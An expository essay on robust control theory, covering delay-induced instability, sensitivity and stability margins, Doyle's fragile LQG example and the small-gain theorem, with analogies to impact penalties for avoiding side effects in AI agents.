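# Lessons from robust control for optimizers acting on incomplete models of the world

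## Acting on a model that leaves things out

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that deals with differences between a physical system and the mathematical model used to design its controller. Every model leaves something out. A model of an aircraft may treat the wings as rigid when they bend, and a model of a heating system may ignore the time hot water spends in the pipes. A controller that works perfectly on the model can therefore shake the real aircraft or overheat the real house. Engineers can use robust control theory to specify how wrong a model might be and to prove that a controller will keep working despite errors of that size. This protection usually reduces performance somewhat, and engineers can often calculate by how much.

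Software agents that plan and learn have a related problem. They choose the actions that score best according to a model of the world and a written objective, and their designers will have left things out of both. AI safety researchers have proposed methods to keep these agents from damaging things that nobody thought to mention, and several are much like what control engineers do. Whether the similarity is useful depends on what the designers left out.

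### A shower with a long pipe

A person who keeps adjusting the hot tap in a shower is part of a control system. Peet (2018) uses this example in *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations* to introduce systems with delay. The *plant* is the system under control, here the tap, the pipe and the water. The *controller* is whatever adjusts the plant, here the bather. The two form a *feedback* loop because each adjustment depends on the temperature the last one produced.

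Suppose the bather turns the tap at a rate proportional to the error. Write x for the difference between the water temperature and the comfortable one, and k for the gain, which measures how strongly the bather reacts. If hot water arrived at once, the temperature would follow

dx/dt = −k·x(t).

The error then shrinks exponentially for any positive k, and a larger k shrinks it faster. A bather who trusted this equation would conclude that correcting the error more aggressively is always better.

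In a real shower the water takes some time τ to travel from the tap to the head, so the equation becomes

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ).

With the delay, the temperature settles only if k is below π/(2τ). For a two-second delay, the limit is about 0.79 per second. Exactly at the limit, the temperature oscillates forever with a period of four delays, or eight seconds. The correction the bather makes when the water is coldest arrives a quarter of a cycle later, when the temperature is already comfortable and rising, and pushes it too high. Above the limit, each swing is larger than the one before, and, as Peet remarks, a bather who is impatient enough gets scalded.

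Engineers call a loop *stable* if bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. The delay-free equation is the *nominal model*, the simplified description used to design the controller. The pipe delay is part of the *unmodeled dynamics*, the behaviour of the real system that the nominal model leaves out. This omission matters because more gain is always better in the nominal model but eventually makes the loop unstable in the real shower.

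Delay is also a problem for thermostats. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, note that a good thermostat switches the heater off before the room reaches the set temperature, to allow for lags in the heating plant and the sensor. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) mentions the regulation of blood pressure after a person stands up, and works through a case in which a controller works well with a delay that its designer knew about. If the delay in the plant increases and the controller stays the same, the corrections amplify the error. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, lists two bad properties of feedback, first that it can cause instability and second that it carries measurement noise into the system. Its benefits include weakening disturbances and making good systems out of bad components.

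### Noise, wrong numbers and missing dynamics

Someone can be ignorant of a plant in several ways, and they call for different remedies. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, write the plant as

y = (P + Δ)u + n.

Here u is the controller's action, y the output, P the nominal model, n an unknown noise or disturbance, and Δ the unknown difference between the real plant and the model. One example is the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose ten-metre mirror consists of 36 hexagonal segments that a control system must keep aligned. Wind gusts push on the segments, as does gravity when the telescope turns, and these forces belong in n. The segments, actuators and sensors also respond to commands in ways that no equation captures exactly, and this mismatch belongs in Δ.

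Noise adds to the output whatever the controller does, so in a linear loop it can make the result worse but cannot make the loop unstable. The error Δ can cause instability because it multiplies the controller's action. A more forceful controller increases the error's effect on the output, which the sensors measure and the controller then reacts to.

Part of Δ may be error in the values of the model's parameters. Åström and Murray designed a cruise control for a car of 1,600 kilograms travelling in fourth gear at 25 metres per second. They then simulated it climbing a hill with masses up to 2,000 kilograms, in third to fifth gear, at speeds from 10 to 40 metres per second. Across these simulations, the largest speed error ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second, and the car settled in about 15 seconds. This kind of error is easy to check for because the form of the equation is right and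 only its coefficients are in doubt, so an engineer can try the range of possible values.

The cruise-control model also left out the details of combustion and the small processing delays of the engine's computer. The equation has no terms for these, so there are no coefficients to vary. An engineer can instead assume that the missing part is some dynamic system whose response never exceeds a stated size, and design for every system that fits this description. The collection of possible plants is the *uncertainty set*. A guarantee then covers only the members of this set, and Doyle and colleagues admit that going from any model to the real plant takes a "leap of faith".

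Comparing a model with the plant before connecting the controller does not reliably reveal whether an omission matters. Åström and Murray give an example with two plants. The first has a gain of 100 and a time constant of one second, and the second is identical except for two extra lags of a fortieth of a second each. Their responses to the same sudden input are barely distinguishable, but under the same simple feedback the first settles and the second becomes unstable. With the extra lags, the plant is stable under this feedback only if its gain is below about 84. In another of their examples, one plant is stable on its own and the other is not, yet the two behave almost identically under feedback. The size of a modelling error therefore depends on how the model will be used.

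*Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) adds that a model is usually good only for inputs within some range of amplitude and speed. Outside that range, the plant and the model may behave in grossly different ways. The people who supply models seldom write the range down, and the paper observes that systems theory has no "truth in modeling" law requiring them to.

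### Loop gain, sensitivity and margins

Engineers work out how much error a feedback loop can tolerate by analyzing it one frequency at a time. If a steady sine wave drives a stable linear system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, but its amplitude may differ and it may be shifted in time. The ratio of output amplitude to input amplitude is the gain at that frequency. The time shift, measured in degrees of a 360-degree cycle, is the phase. The *frequency response* is the gain and phase at every frequency. A pure delay leaves the amplitude unchanged and adds a phase lag that grows with frequency. For example, a two-second delay adds a lag of about 7 degrees to a wave with a 100-second period and 90 degrees to a wave with an eight-second period.

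Now imagine cutting the loop at one point, sending a wave in at the cut and measuring what comes back. The ratio is the *loop gain* L, the product of the plant's response and the controller's. It is a complex number, because it has to record both height and phase. If a disturbance d adds to the output and the controller feeds the output back with a minus sign, then y = d − L·y, which gives y = d/(1 + L). Two quantities follow:

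S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

S is the *sensitivity*, the factor by which feedback shrinks or amplifies a disturbance. T, the *complementary sensitivity*, is the factor by which both commands and measurement noise reach the output. S gets its name because, as Doyle and colleagues calculate, a small percentage change in the plant changes T by S times that percentage. Where L is very large, S is nearly zero and the exact plant hardly matters, so a good system can be built from bad components.

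Adding the two fractions gives S + T = 1 at every frequency, whatever the controller. Johansson, of KTH in Stockholm, calls this the first trade-off in lecture slides. The loop suppresses disturbances better when S is small and withstands noise and unmodeled dynamics better when T is small, but no design can make both small at the same frequency. Designers usually make S small at low frequencies, where the model is good, and T small at high frequencies, where most unmodeled dynamics lie.

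In between, L has to pass from large to small, which is dangerous if it passes close to −1. At −1, a wave returns at its original height but half a cycle late. The minus sign in the feedback inverts it, so it lines up with the original wave and sustains itself. As L approaches −1, 1 + L approaches zero and S becomes very large.

Åström and Murray use the loop L = 3/(s + 1)³, where s is the imaginary unit times the frequency. It represents three one-second lags in series with a total gain of three. The three quantities have the following sizes.

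| Frequency (radians per second) | L | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.3 | 0.68 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.73 | 0.375 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.003 |

The loop cuts a constant disturbance to a quarter, more than doubles one that repeats about every five seconds, and does nothing about fast ones. (The sizes need not add up to one, because S and T are complex. At 1.73 they are 1.6 and −0.6.)

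The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop gain could grow before the loop became unstable. At 1.73 radians per second the lag is 180 degrees and L has size 3/8, so the gain margin is 8/3, or 2.67. The *phase margin* is the extra lag that would make the loop unstable, measured at the frequency where L has size one. Here that frequency is 1.04 radians per second and the margin is 41.7 degrees. An unmodeled delay of 0.7 seconds adds that much lag at this frequency, which is enough to destabilise the loop.

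The same arithmetic applies to the shower. Without the pipe, its phase margin is 90 degrees for every k and its gain margin is infinite. Those margins look very safe, but they don't by themselves show how much delay the loop can tolerate. L has magnitude one at frequency k, where a 90-degree lag corresponds to a delay of π/(2k) seconds, which is Peet's limit rearranged. If the bather doubles the gain, the tolerable delay halves even though the phase margin is unchanged.

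Åström and Murray regard a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees and a gain margin of 2 to 5 as reasonable, but they also construct a loop that oscillates badly despite a phase margin of 70 degrees and a gain margin of 266. It oscillates because L passes close to −1 in a direction that neither margin measures. The peak of S, which is about 3.7 for this loop, does reflect the problem because it is the reciprocal of the shortest distance between L and −1.

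### Why the subject arose in the late 1970s

The classical feedback theory of Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode already included margins. From about 1960, though, academic control theory turned to optimal control, in which the designer writes down a model and a cost and computes the controller that minimises the cost. The leading version, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, assumes a linear plant, a quadratic cost and random noise with a known distribution. In the equation above, it models n in detail and sets Δ to zero. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, recalls that it had relatively little impact on practical feedback design.

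Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, place the crisis in 1975 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the laboratory of Michael Athans, who had been a leading proponent of LQG. In one design study, an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. Another study, for the F-8C Crusader aircraft, ended with a recommendation to use "common sense pragmatic techniques" to repair what the theory had produced.

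Classical margins could not simply be applied to these vehicles, because they had several control loops at once. Lehtomaki and colleagues quote a military specification under which engineers were to vary one loop while holding the others at their nominal values. But a change in altitude or speed alters the effect of all an aircraft's control surfaces together. In 1978 John Doyle published a small example of an LQG controller whose margins could be arbitrarily small. By the early 1980s the field had a workable mathematics of uncertain plants.

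Parrilo (2019) concludes in *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals* that optimality does not guarantee robustness and may even hurt it. The lecture was for a machine learning course, and the types of controlled system it covers include the Markov decision process, the one most AI researchers use.

### Decision processes and side effects

A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a *reward* for each state, and the probabilities of moving to each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history makes no further difference to those probabilities. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Its *value function* gives the total reward to expect from a state x₀ onward if the agent follows the policy:

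V(x₀) = expected value of R(x₀) + γR(x₁) + γ²R(x₂) + …

The discount γ, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state.

The agent's policy corresponds to the controller, its environment to the plant, and the probabilities it plans with to the nominal model. Because the model includes randomness, the agent can plan correctly for noise that its designer foresaw. But the probabilities may be wrong, as the car's mass may be, or the states may leave out a variable that affects what happens next, as the simple shower equation leaves out the water already in the pipe.

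The reward can also leave things out. A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that its task did not require and its objective did not count. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the true reward into a part about the task and a part about how to treat the environment while doing it. Designers find the task part fairly easy to write because the task is why they are building the agent, but the environment part would have to cover everything that ought to stay as it is. Lindner and colleagues consider only side effects that would remain even if an oracle supplied an optimal policy for the specified reward, so a better optimizer would not remove them.

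An *impact penalty* is a rough substitute for the missing part of the reward. Its general form is

R(xₜ) = R_spec(xₜ) − λ·d(xₜ, bₜ).

R_spec is the reward the designer wrote. The *baseline* bₜ is the state used for comparison, often the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, for instance by counting the situations the agent has made unreachable. The *penalty weight* λ sets how strongly that distance is penalized.

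Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a parcel across a room and loses one point per step. The direct route takes four steps but knocks over a vase, and going around the vase takes six. The robot therefore takes the direct route, which scores 6 points instead of 4. Suppose the designer then adds a penalty of λ points for each object that ends up somewhere other than where it would have been had the robot stayed still. The direct route moves both the parcel and the vase, so it scores 6 − 2λ. The longer route moves only the parcel and scores 4 − λ, and doing nothing scores zero. The robot goes around the vase if λ is between 2 and 4, but if λ is greater than 4 it stays still and doesn't deliver the parcel.

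In that example, the robot's model correctly predicted the broken vase, but the specified reward gave the vase no weight. The objective omitted a value, so the penalty helped, and better physics would have changed nothing. Suppose instead that λ is 3 and that a loose floorboard on the longer route will tip the vase over, but the robot's model of the dynamics omits the loose floorboard. The predicted distance from the baseline is the same as before, so the robot takes the longer route and breaks the vase despite the penalty. Raising λ above 4 would save the vase, but only because the robot would then do nothing at all. Lindner and colleagues accept that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions to keep side effects small.

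Robust control allows for errors in the model but not in the objective. Doyle and colleagues state its general design problem as finding a controller that keeps the size of certain signals within a given limit, for a given set of plants and disturbances. The set of plants can be broad enough to cover uncertainty about the real one, but the designer chooses the signals and the limit, which are assumed to be correct. For example, a shower controller with large margins will hold the water at 60 degrees Celsius, which is hot enough to scald, if someone sets it to that temperature.

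Formally, a designer can also put several reward functions into the uncertainty set and choose the action that does best under the least favourable one. It is hard to decide which reward functions to include. An engineer can measure a plant's response many times, at many frequencies, and use the scatter to bound the model's error, but it is much less clear what experiment would bound the error in a list of things people care about.

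## An optimal controller with no safety margin: Doyle's 1978 example

*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that optimal LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins. Doyle's example is a plant with only two state variables. He computed the optimal LQG controller for it and examined how far the real actuator's strength could differ from the modelled strength before the loop became unstable.

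The question was worth asking because one half of an LQG controller, taken by itself, has excellent margins.

### The regulator that measures everything

A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises a quadratic cost on a linear plant and measures every state variable directly. A plant with one variable is enough to show where its margins come from. Let

dx/dt = x + u,

so that x grows by itself unless the control u pushes back. The designer picks a weight q and looks for the control that minimises the total of q·x² + u² over time. A large q makes effort cheap compared with deviations. The solution is u = −k·x, with k = 1 + √(1 + q).

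Now suppose the real actuator is m times as strong as the modelled one. The loop becomes dx/dt = (1 − m·k)·x, which settles if m·k is greater than 1. Since k is greater than 2 for every positive q, the loop settles for any m of one half or more, with no upper limit.

The same limits hold for regulators with many variables. The loop gain L of an LQR satisfies |1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency (the return-difference inequality), so L never comes closer than one unit to the dangerous point −1. The loop therefore stays stable if the gain halves (a drop of 6 decibels) or rises without limit, or if the phase lag grows by up to 60 degrees. Safonov and Fan credit the gain result to P. K. Wong's 1975 master's thesis and the phase result to Safonov and Athans in 1976. Both results hold when all the actuators change at once, the case that testing one loop at a time missed.

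Engineers still rely on this guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR-based controller with a rival design for an aircraft prone to rolling oscillations. The rival's margins were just as large on the plant studied, but the LQR margins are proven for every flight condition a production design would have to handle.

The guarantee has conditions, though. *Control System Design*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, states it for costs without a term that multiplies state by control. It also applies only to controllers that act continuously. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an LQR that acts in discrete steps, as digital controllers do, and tolerates only an arbitrarily small increase in gain even though it measures the full state.

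### Estimating what the sensors miss

Most plants have variables that no sensor measures. An LQG controller estimates them with a *Kalman filter*, which is a copy of the model that runs alongside the plant. The filter predicts the next sensor reading, compares it with the actual one, and corrects its estimate in proportion to the discrepancy. It makes larger corrections if the designer has assumed strong disturbances and an accurate sensor, and smaller ones if the designer has assumed a noisy sensor. The controller then applies the LQR rule to the estimate as if it were the true state.

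If the model is exact, this combination is optimal, and the designer can compute the regulator and the filter separately. But the filter predicts with the nominal model, including the actuator's nominal strength. If the real actuator is 5 percent stronger, the plant moves more than predicted, and the filter corrects for the extra motion as though it were noise.

### The two-state plant

Doyle's plant, with the actuator strength m written in, is

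dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v.

The sensor reading y shows only x₁. The disturbance w has intensity σ and strikes both variables equally, while the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and the design assumes that m = 1. The optimal regulator multiplies the estimated sum of x₁ and x₂ by −f, and the filter multiplies each discrepancy by d and applies that correction to both estimates, where

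f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

The plant and the filter together have four variables, and the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial determine whether deviations die away. Stability requires every coefficient of this polynomial to be positive. Two of them depend on m, which gives Doyle's conditions:

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f > 0.

The first limits how strong the actuator can be. With q = σ = 1, both f and d are about 4.24 and their product is 17.9, so the loop fails if the actuator is about 6 percent too strong. With q = σ = 10,000, the product is about 10,400, and the loop fails if the actuator is 0.01 percent too strong.

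The second condition limits how weak the actuator can be. At q = σ = 1 it allows a shortfall of 12.5 percent. But positive coefficients are necessary for stability, not sufficient, and the full test on the polynomial lowers the limit to 7.9 percent. The table compares the full limits with those of the same regulator when it can measure both variables, in which case the loop is stable whenever m > 2/f.

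| q and σ | Safe values of m, both variables measured | Safe values of m, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.47 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 100 | above 0.16 | 0.938 to 1.007 |
| 10,000 | above 0.02 | 0.9905 to 1.0001 |

As q and σ rise, the regulator that measures everything becomes more tolerant of a wrong actuator, and the one with the filter becomes less tolerant of an actuator that is too strong. (The first kind does pay in another currency. Between the top row and the bottom one its phase margin grows from 62 to 89 degrees, but the delay it can withstand drops from 0.27 seconds to 0.015.)

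### Why cheaper effort shrinks the margin

Doyle's first condition requires that the actuator error, multiplied by the filter gain d and the regulator gain f, stay below 1. The optimal f is large when the design puts little penalty on control effort, and the optimal d is large when the designer assumes strong disturbances. Large gains are then right for the nominal plant, but they magnify the error.

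The cost function helps to explain the physical failure because it penalizes x₁ and x₂ only through their sum. With q = 10,000, the optimal regulator removes the sum in about a hundredth of a second but leaves x₁ and x₂ large and opposite, and they decay over roughly a hundred seconds. This slow decay adds very little to the cost, so the optimization does not speed it up. If the controller measures both variables, an actuator error changes the rate of decay but can't turn it into growth. If the controller relies on the filter, the error also corrupts the estimate, and x₁ and x₂ can slowly grow instead.

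A gentler controller is safer, but not by much. The plant is unstable and takes some minimum effort to stabilize, so f and d never fall below 4, and their product never falls below 16. The loop therefore fails at an excess of 6.25 percent or less, whatever weights the designer picks. Penalizing action more heavily, roughly as a penalty weight does in an AI agent, does not by itself produce a usable margin here.

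Doyle pointed out that engineers had often used a small penalty on control effort, or a large assumed disturbance, as informal ways to improve a loop. He also wrote that stable plants can have vanishing margins. Lee and colleagues construct such a plant in discrete time, along with a discrete version of Doyle's plant in which the control penalty and the sensor noise shrink together. As they shrink, the best achievable value of the objective approaches a constant, but a learning algorithm that has to estimate the actuator strength needs more and more data. By their formula, making both quantities a hundred times smaller requires about a thousand times as much data to get equally close to the optimum. They call the example contrived, but expect similar sensitivity in plants that respond much more strongly in some directions than in others.

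A less contrived case comes from LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves with lasers and suspended mirrors. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG controllers for mirror alignment with a hand-tuned one. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both measures of performance had a poor phase margin. The margins got worse as the design put more weight on one of those measures, the distance at which LIGO can detect merging neutron stars. The paper's solution is to keep the LQG objective but limit how much the loop may amplify signals at any frequency.

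### Fictitious noise

Doyle suggested a remedy in the last paragraph of his note. The designer can add fictitious noise to the model used to design the filter, deliberately giving up optimality for the real noise.

Invented noise is useful when it is assumed to enter at the actuator, because that is where an error in m would appear. The filter then corrects its estimate of x₂ much more than its estimate of x₁, which is the right response to an actuator that is stronger or weaker than expected. More of the disturbance w, by contrast, makes Doyle's loop worse, as the table shows. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) described an adjustment procedure that makes the loop approach that of the regulator that measures everything, a method that became known as *loop transfer recovery*.

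The next table shows how much the recovery degrades performance for Doyle's plant at q = σ = 1. The added noise affects only the design of the filter. The last column gives the value of the cost function under the real noise with m exactly 1, as a multiple of the optimum.

| Intensity of added noise | Safe values of m | Cost if the model is exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 2.5 |
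| 10,000 | 0.60 to 2.45 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.05 | about 600 |

The cost rises because the filter now follows the sensor so closely that sensor noise drives the actuator. Few designers would accept the cost in the last row. The cost in the second row also looks high, but the optimal controller is unstable at m = 1.06, where its cost has no limit. How much noise to add depends on how well the designer knows m. Lee and colleagues make the same point about learning, where added noise gives protection while data are scarce but only worsens performance once there are enough data to identify the plant accurately.

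*An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) traces considerable research in the 1980s back to Doyle's example, most of it on how to restore the lost margins. Restoring them is not always possible, because some plants, including certain ones that first respond in the wrong direction, are fragile under any controller.

A similar method works for controllers that learn by trial and error. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) treat a discrete-time version of Doyle's problem as a reinforcement learning task. The optimal policy becomes unstable if the gain rises by 0.07 percent or falls by 2 percent. Learning without a model doesn't prevent this, because an algorithm that finds the best policy for the training plant will find this one. Venkataraman and Seiler propose adding random perturbations at the plant's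 input during training. The size of the perturbations determines how much performance the designer gives up for robustness.

### Recht on optimization as a design philosophy

Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on feedback and learning at Berkeley, used Doyle's example in March 2026 to question whether optimization is a sound basis for engineering. A week earlier, in *Maximum Principles* (2026), he had described how machine learning courses present control as writing down a model and a goal, then running an algorithm to find the best feedback controller. He asked why anyone would need the textbooks if that were enough.

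Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, gives two answers. The first is that exact optimization is usually out of reach. With many stages and noisy measurements, computing the optimal policy is intractable or even undecidable, so the software isn't solving the problem as stated. The second is that optimal controllers can be fragile. LQR is tractable and has good margins, but he calls those margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion", since they vanish when the controller has to estimate the system's state in the statistically correct way. He says that someone who only minimises cost gets "cheap, fragile garbage". In his view, optimal control is a useful scaffold because a few weights are easier to adjust than dozens of separate gains, but real robustness comes from engineering experience, simulation and pilot programmes.

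The first answer does not depend on Doyle's example, but the second goes further than the example supports. Recht describes nearly all optimal control beyond LQR as inherently fragile. Doyle proved only that optimality does not guarantee a safety margin, which leaves open how many optimal controllers are fragile in practice.

He also recommends that designers write everything they might care about into the cost, the constraints or the solution heuristics. For Doyle's plant, the cost is the least promising of the three. The designer already cares about the right things, and no extra term in x and u can account for the fact that m might be 1.06 while every candidate controller is scored on a plant with m = 1. The designer has to change the plants used for scoring, as an uncertainty set does, or distort the filter, as Doyle proposed.

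### Checking each design

Defenders of LQG accept the example but deny that it invalidates the method. Ursu and Toader (2026) write that the shortcoming cannot compromise the entire theory, because the designer can repair a bad loop by adjusting free parameters such as fictitious noise. Doyle similarly concluded that LQG designers, like their classical predecessors, must test the margins of each design.

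These tests are easy for a linear plant. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) warn that an LQG controller may work at the nominal gain but fail at 0.9 or 1.1 times that value, and advise students to use the time the method saves to verify the result. The result is often acceptable. An ordinary LQG design in course notes from UC Berkeley (2016) tolerates a threefold increase in gain and 33 degrees of extra phase lag. The corresponding LQR has no upper gain limit and a phase margin of 65.5 degrees, so adding the filter about halved the phase margin but left the loop usable. Bernhardsson and Åström list spacecraft and aircraft among the method's successes and note that good models are often available in those applications.

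This is a good defence of LQG as a tool for producing candidate controllers, provided that somebody rejects the bad ones. The defence is weaker when nobody knows which errors to test for. In *Reticulating Splines* (2026), Recht observes that a model has to be "perfect in exactly the right places" and that engineers usually can't identify those places in advance. A sweep over m exposes the problem in Doyle's plant in seconds, but only because m is already in the equations.

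Control theorists kept using optimization after Doyle's 1978 example. Looking back in 1996, Doyle judged that the distinction between optimal and robust control had effectively disappeared and that optimal control methods were used throughout robust control theory.

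## Guaranteeing stability when the model omits a delay

The optimal controllers in Doyle's 1978 example were fragile because each candidate controller was evaluated on only one plant. In robust control, engineers evaluate candidates on a set of plants and accept only controllers that keep every plant in the set stable. This requires checking infinitely many plants at once, and control researchers found a way to do it around 1980. In the simplest case, the engineer plots one curve against frequency and checks that it stays below 1.

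Robust control is for an engineer who knows only roughly how wrong the model may be at each frequency. The shower equation with a delay of 0.1 seconds shows how much gain that engineer has to give up. Its nominal plant is an *integrator*, P = 1/s, whose output changes at a rate equal to its input. The controller multiplies the error by a gain K. An engineer who knew about the delay could calculate directly from the shower's limit of π/(2τ) that K has to be below about 15.7.

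### A disc of possible plants

The most common description, *multiplicative uncertainty*, writes the real plant as

P_true = (1 + WΔ)P.

The product WΔ is the model's error as a fraction of the model. The engineer chooses W, a weight whose size at each frequency is the largest relative error expected there. Δ can be any stable system whose gain is at most 1 at every frequency.

If the uncertainty weight W has magnitude 0.2 at some frequency, the plant's response there may differ from the model's by up to 20 percent. It may be up to a fifth stronger, a fifth weaker, or 11.5 degrees out of phase. The possible values of P_true/P, the plant's response divided by the model's, fill a disc of radius 0.2 around 1 in the complex plane. To choose W from measurements, Doyle and colleagues divide each measured response by the model's, subtract 1, and make W at least as large as the magnitude of every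 result at each frequency. W usually rises with frequency because models are less accurate at high frequencies.

At frequency ω, a delay of τ seconds multiplies the plant's response by e^(−jωτ), where j is the imaginary unit. This number has magnitude 1 and angle −ωτ. The relative error from omitting the delay is the number's distance from 1, which is 2 sin(ωτ/2) until it peaks at 2. For a delay of 0.1 seconds, the model is wrong by 10 percent at 1 radian per second, by 96 percent at 10, and by 200 percent at 31. Once the error can exceed 100 percent, the disc of possible responses contains zero, and the real response could have any phase.

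### The small-gain theorem

George Zames proved in 1966 that two stable systems connected in a loop form a stable loop if the product of their largest gains is less than 1. This result is called the *small-gain theorem*. Each trip around the loop multiplies a signal's size by at most a fixed factor r, which is below 1, so the signal and its successive returns add up to at most 1 + r + r² + … times its original size, which is finite. The theorem doesn't use phase, so it still applies when the phase is unknown.

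To use the theorem, the engineer redraws the uncertain control loop as two boxes, with Δ in one and everything else in the other. A signal that leaves Δ passes through the plant and the controller and returns to Δ multiplied by −WT, where T is the complementary sensitivity of the nominal loop. Since the gain of Δ is at most 1, the loop is stable for every allowed Δ if

|WT| < 1 at every frequency.

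The same condition comes out of the algebra. A loop is on the edge of instability when 1 plus its loop gain is zero at some frequency. With the real plant in place of the model, the loop gain L becomes (1 + WΔ)L, and

1 + (1 + WΔ)L = (1 + L)(1 + WΔT).

The first factor on the right is never zero, because the nominal loop is stable. The second is zero only if WΔT equals −1, which cannot happen while |WT| is below 1. Doyle and colleagues complete the proof with Nyquist's criterion, which depends on how many times L circles the point −1. They use this identity to show that the error does not change that number.

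They also prove the converse. If |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, some allowed Δ has the size and phase to make WΔT equal −1 there, and the loop with the corresponding plant is not stable. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, construct this Δ explicitly for plants with many inputs and outputs. The test is therefore exact for the set as described, but the plant that a rejected controller fails to stabilize may be one that could never exist.

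The inequality also quantifies the earlier advice to keep T small where the model is poor. T must be below 0.5 where the model may be 200 percent wrong, but can be as large as 10 where it may be only 10 percent wrong.

### How much gain the delay allows

In the example, T = K/(s + K), which has size K/√(ω² + K²). The simplest weight is |W| = ωτ, because 2 sin(ωτ/2) is never larger than ωτ. The product |WT| then rises with frequency towards τK without reaching it, so the test accepts any K up to 1/τ, or 10, which is 64 percent of the true limit.

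The bound ωτ is crude because it grows without limit as frequency rises, while the real error never exceeds 2. At 1,000 radians per second, the set contains plants whose response is 100 times the nominal one. The controller has to tolerate these plants even though no delay could produce them.

Using the exact error size, *Time Delays in Control Systems* (Mirkin, 2024) obtains a limit on K of 1.4775/τ, which is 14.8 here. The remaining 6 percent gap comes from ignoring phase. At K = 14.8 the test fails at about 20 radians per second, because the set contains a plant that is 35 percent stronger than the model at that frequency and lags it by 90 degrees. The loop would oscillate forever with that plant. A delay of 0.1 seconds produces a lag of 114 degrees at the same frequency and leaves the strength unchanged. The set includes both plants because they are equally far from the model and the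 weight measures only that distance.

Engineers call a design *conservative* when it gives up performance to protect against plants that cannot occur. In Doyle and colleagues' account, the set of possible plants is awkward to calculate with, so the engineer replaces it with a larger set that is easier to handle. Some controller may perform better on the original set than the one designed for the larger set, even if nobody can find it.

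The next table shows what different descriptions of the same delay cost in this loop.

| Description of the error | Largest K that passes |
|---|---|
| Size at most that of 0.21s/(0.1s + 1) | 9.1 |
| Size at most ωτ | 10 |
| Disc centred on a delay of 0.05 seconds | 12.0 |
| Size at most that of τs/(1 + τs/3.46) | 14.1 |
| Exact size, 2 sin(ωτ/2) | 14.8 |
| Smallest disc containing every delay up to 0.1 seconds | 15.3 |
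| Delays and nothing else (the true limit) | 15.7 |

The first row uses a weight that Doyle and colleagues fitted by eye from a plot for a 0.1-second delay. Unlike the straight line ωτ, it levels off at high frequency, as the real error does. But around 10 radians per second, where accuracy matters most to this loop, it is 50% larger than the true error, and it gives a worse result than ωτ. Mirkin's simple weight, in the fourth row, follows the error more closely there and recovers most of the lost gain.

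In the third row, the engineer uses a nominal model with half the delay. The possible errors in either direction are smaller, and so is the disc, but the largest acceptable gain surprisingly drops from 14.8 to 12. This can happen because the smaller disc doesn't lie inside the larger one, so it can contain a harmful plant that the larger disc leaves out. Mirkin finds the same effect in a different plant.

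A coarse description of the uncertainty can also give a stability test that is no stricter than necessary. Doyle and colleagues consider an unstable plant, k/(s − 2), whose gain k lies somewhere between 0.1 and 10. They cover this range with a disc centered at k = 5.05 whose radius is 98 percent of that value. The disc includes phase errors of up to 79 degrees that the real plant never has. For a simple proportional controller, the test requires a controller gain above 20. This matches the true requirement, because the hardest plant in the disc to stabilize is the one with k = 0.1, which is within the real range.

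The extra plants are sometimes real. Mirkin shows that the crude weight ωτ also covers delays that vary over time in any way between zero and 0.1 seconds. With K below 10, the loop stays stable even if the delay changes abruptly. The true limit on K for such delays is 15, so an engineer who relied on the sixth row and set K to 15.3 would be safe only if the delay were constant.

Mirkin thinks that more computation can remove nearly all of the conservatism, but mostly when the engineer is checking a controller that is already fixed. The descriptions that are easy to use while designing a controller tend to be coarser.

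### Performance for every plant in the set

Stability is a low standard, since at K = 14.8 the loop with the real delay is stable but amplifies disturbances near 15 radians per second roughly twentyfold. An engineer will normally also want a limit on the sensitivity, S, for every plant in the set.

A second weight, W₁, expresses the requirement, and the uncertainty weight becomes W₂. The engineer asks that |W₁S| stay below 1 at every frequency, so W₁ is large where disturbances matter most. When the plant changes from P to (1 + W₂Δ)P, the sensitivity changes from S to S/(1 + W₂ΔT). The worst allowed Δ makes the denominator as small as possible, which is 1 − |W₂T|. Requiring |W₁S| to be less than that denominator gives the *robust performance* condition:

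|W₁S| + |W₂T| < 1 at every frequency.

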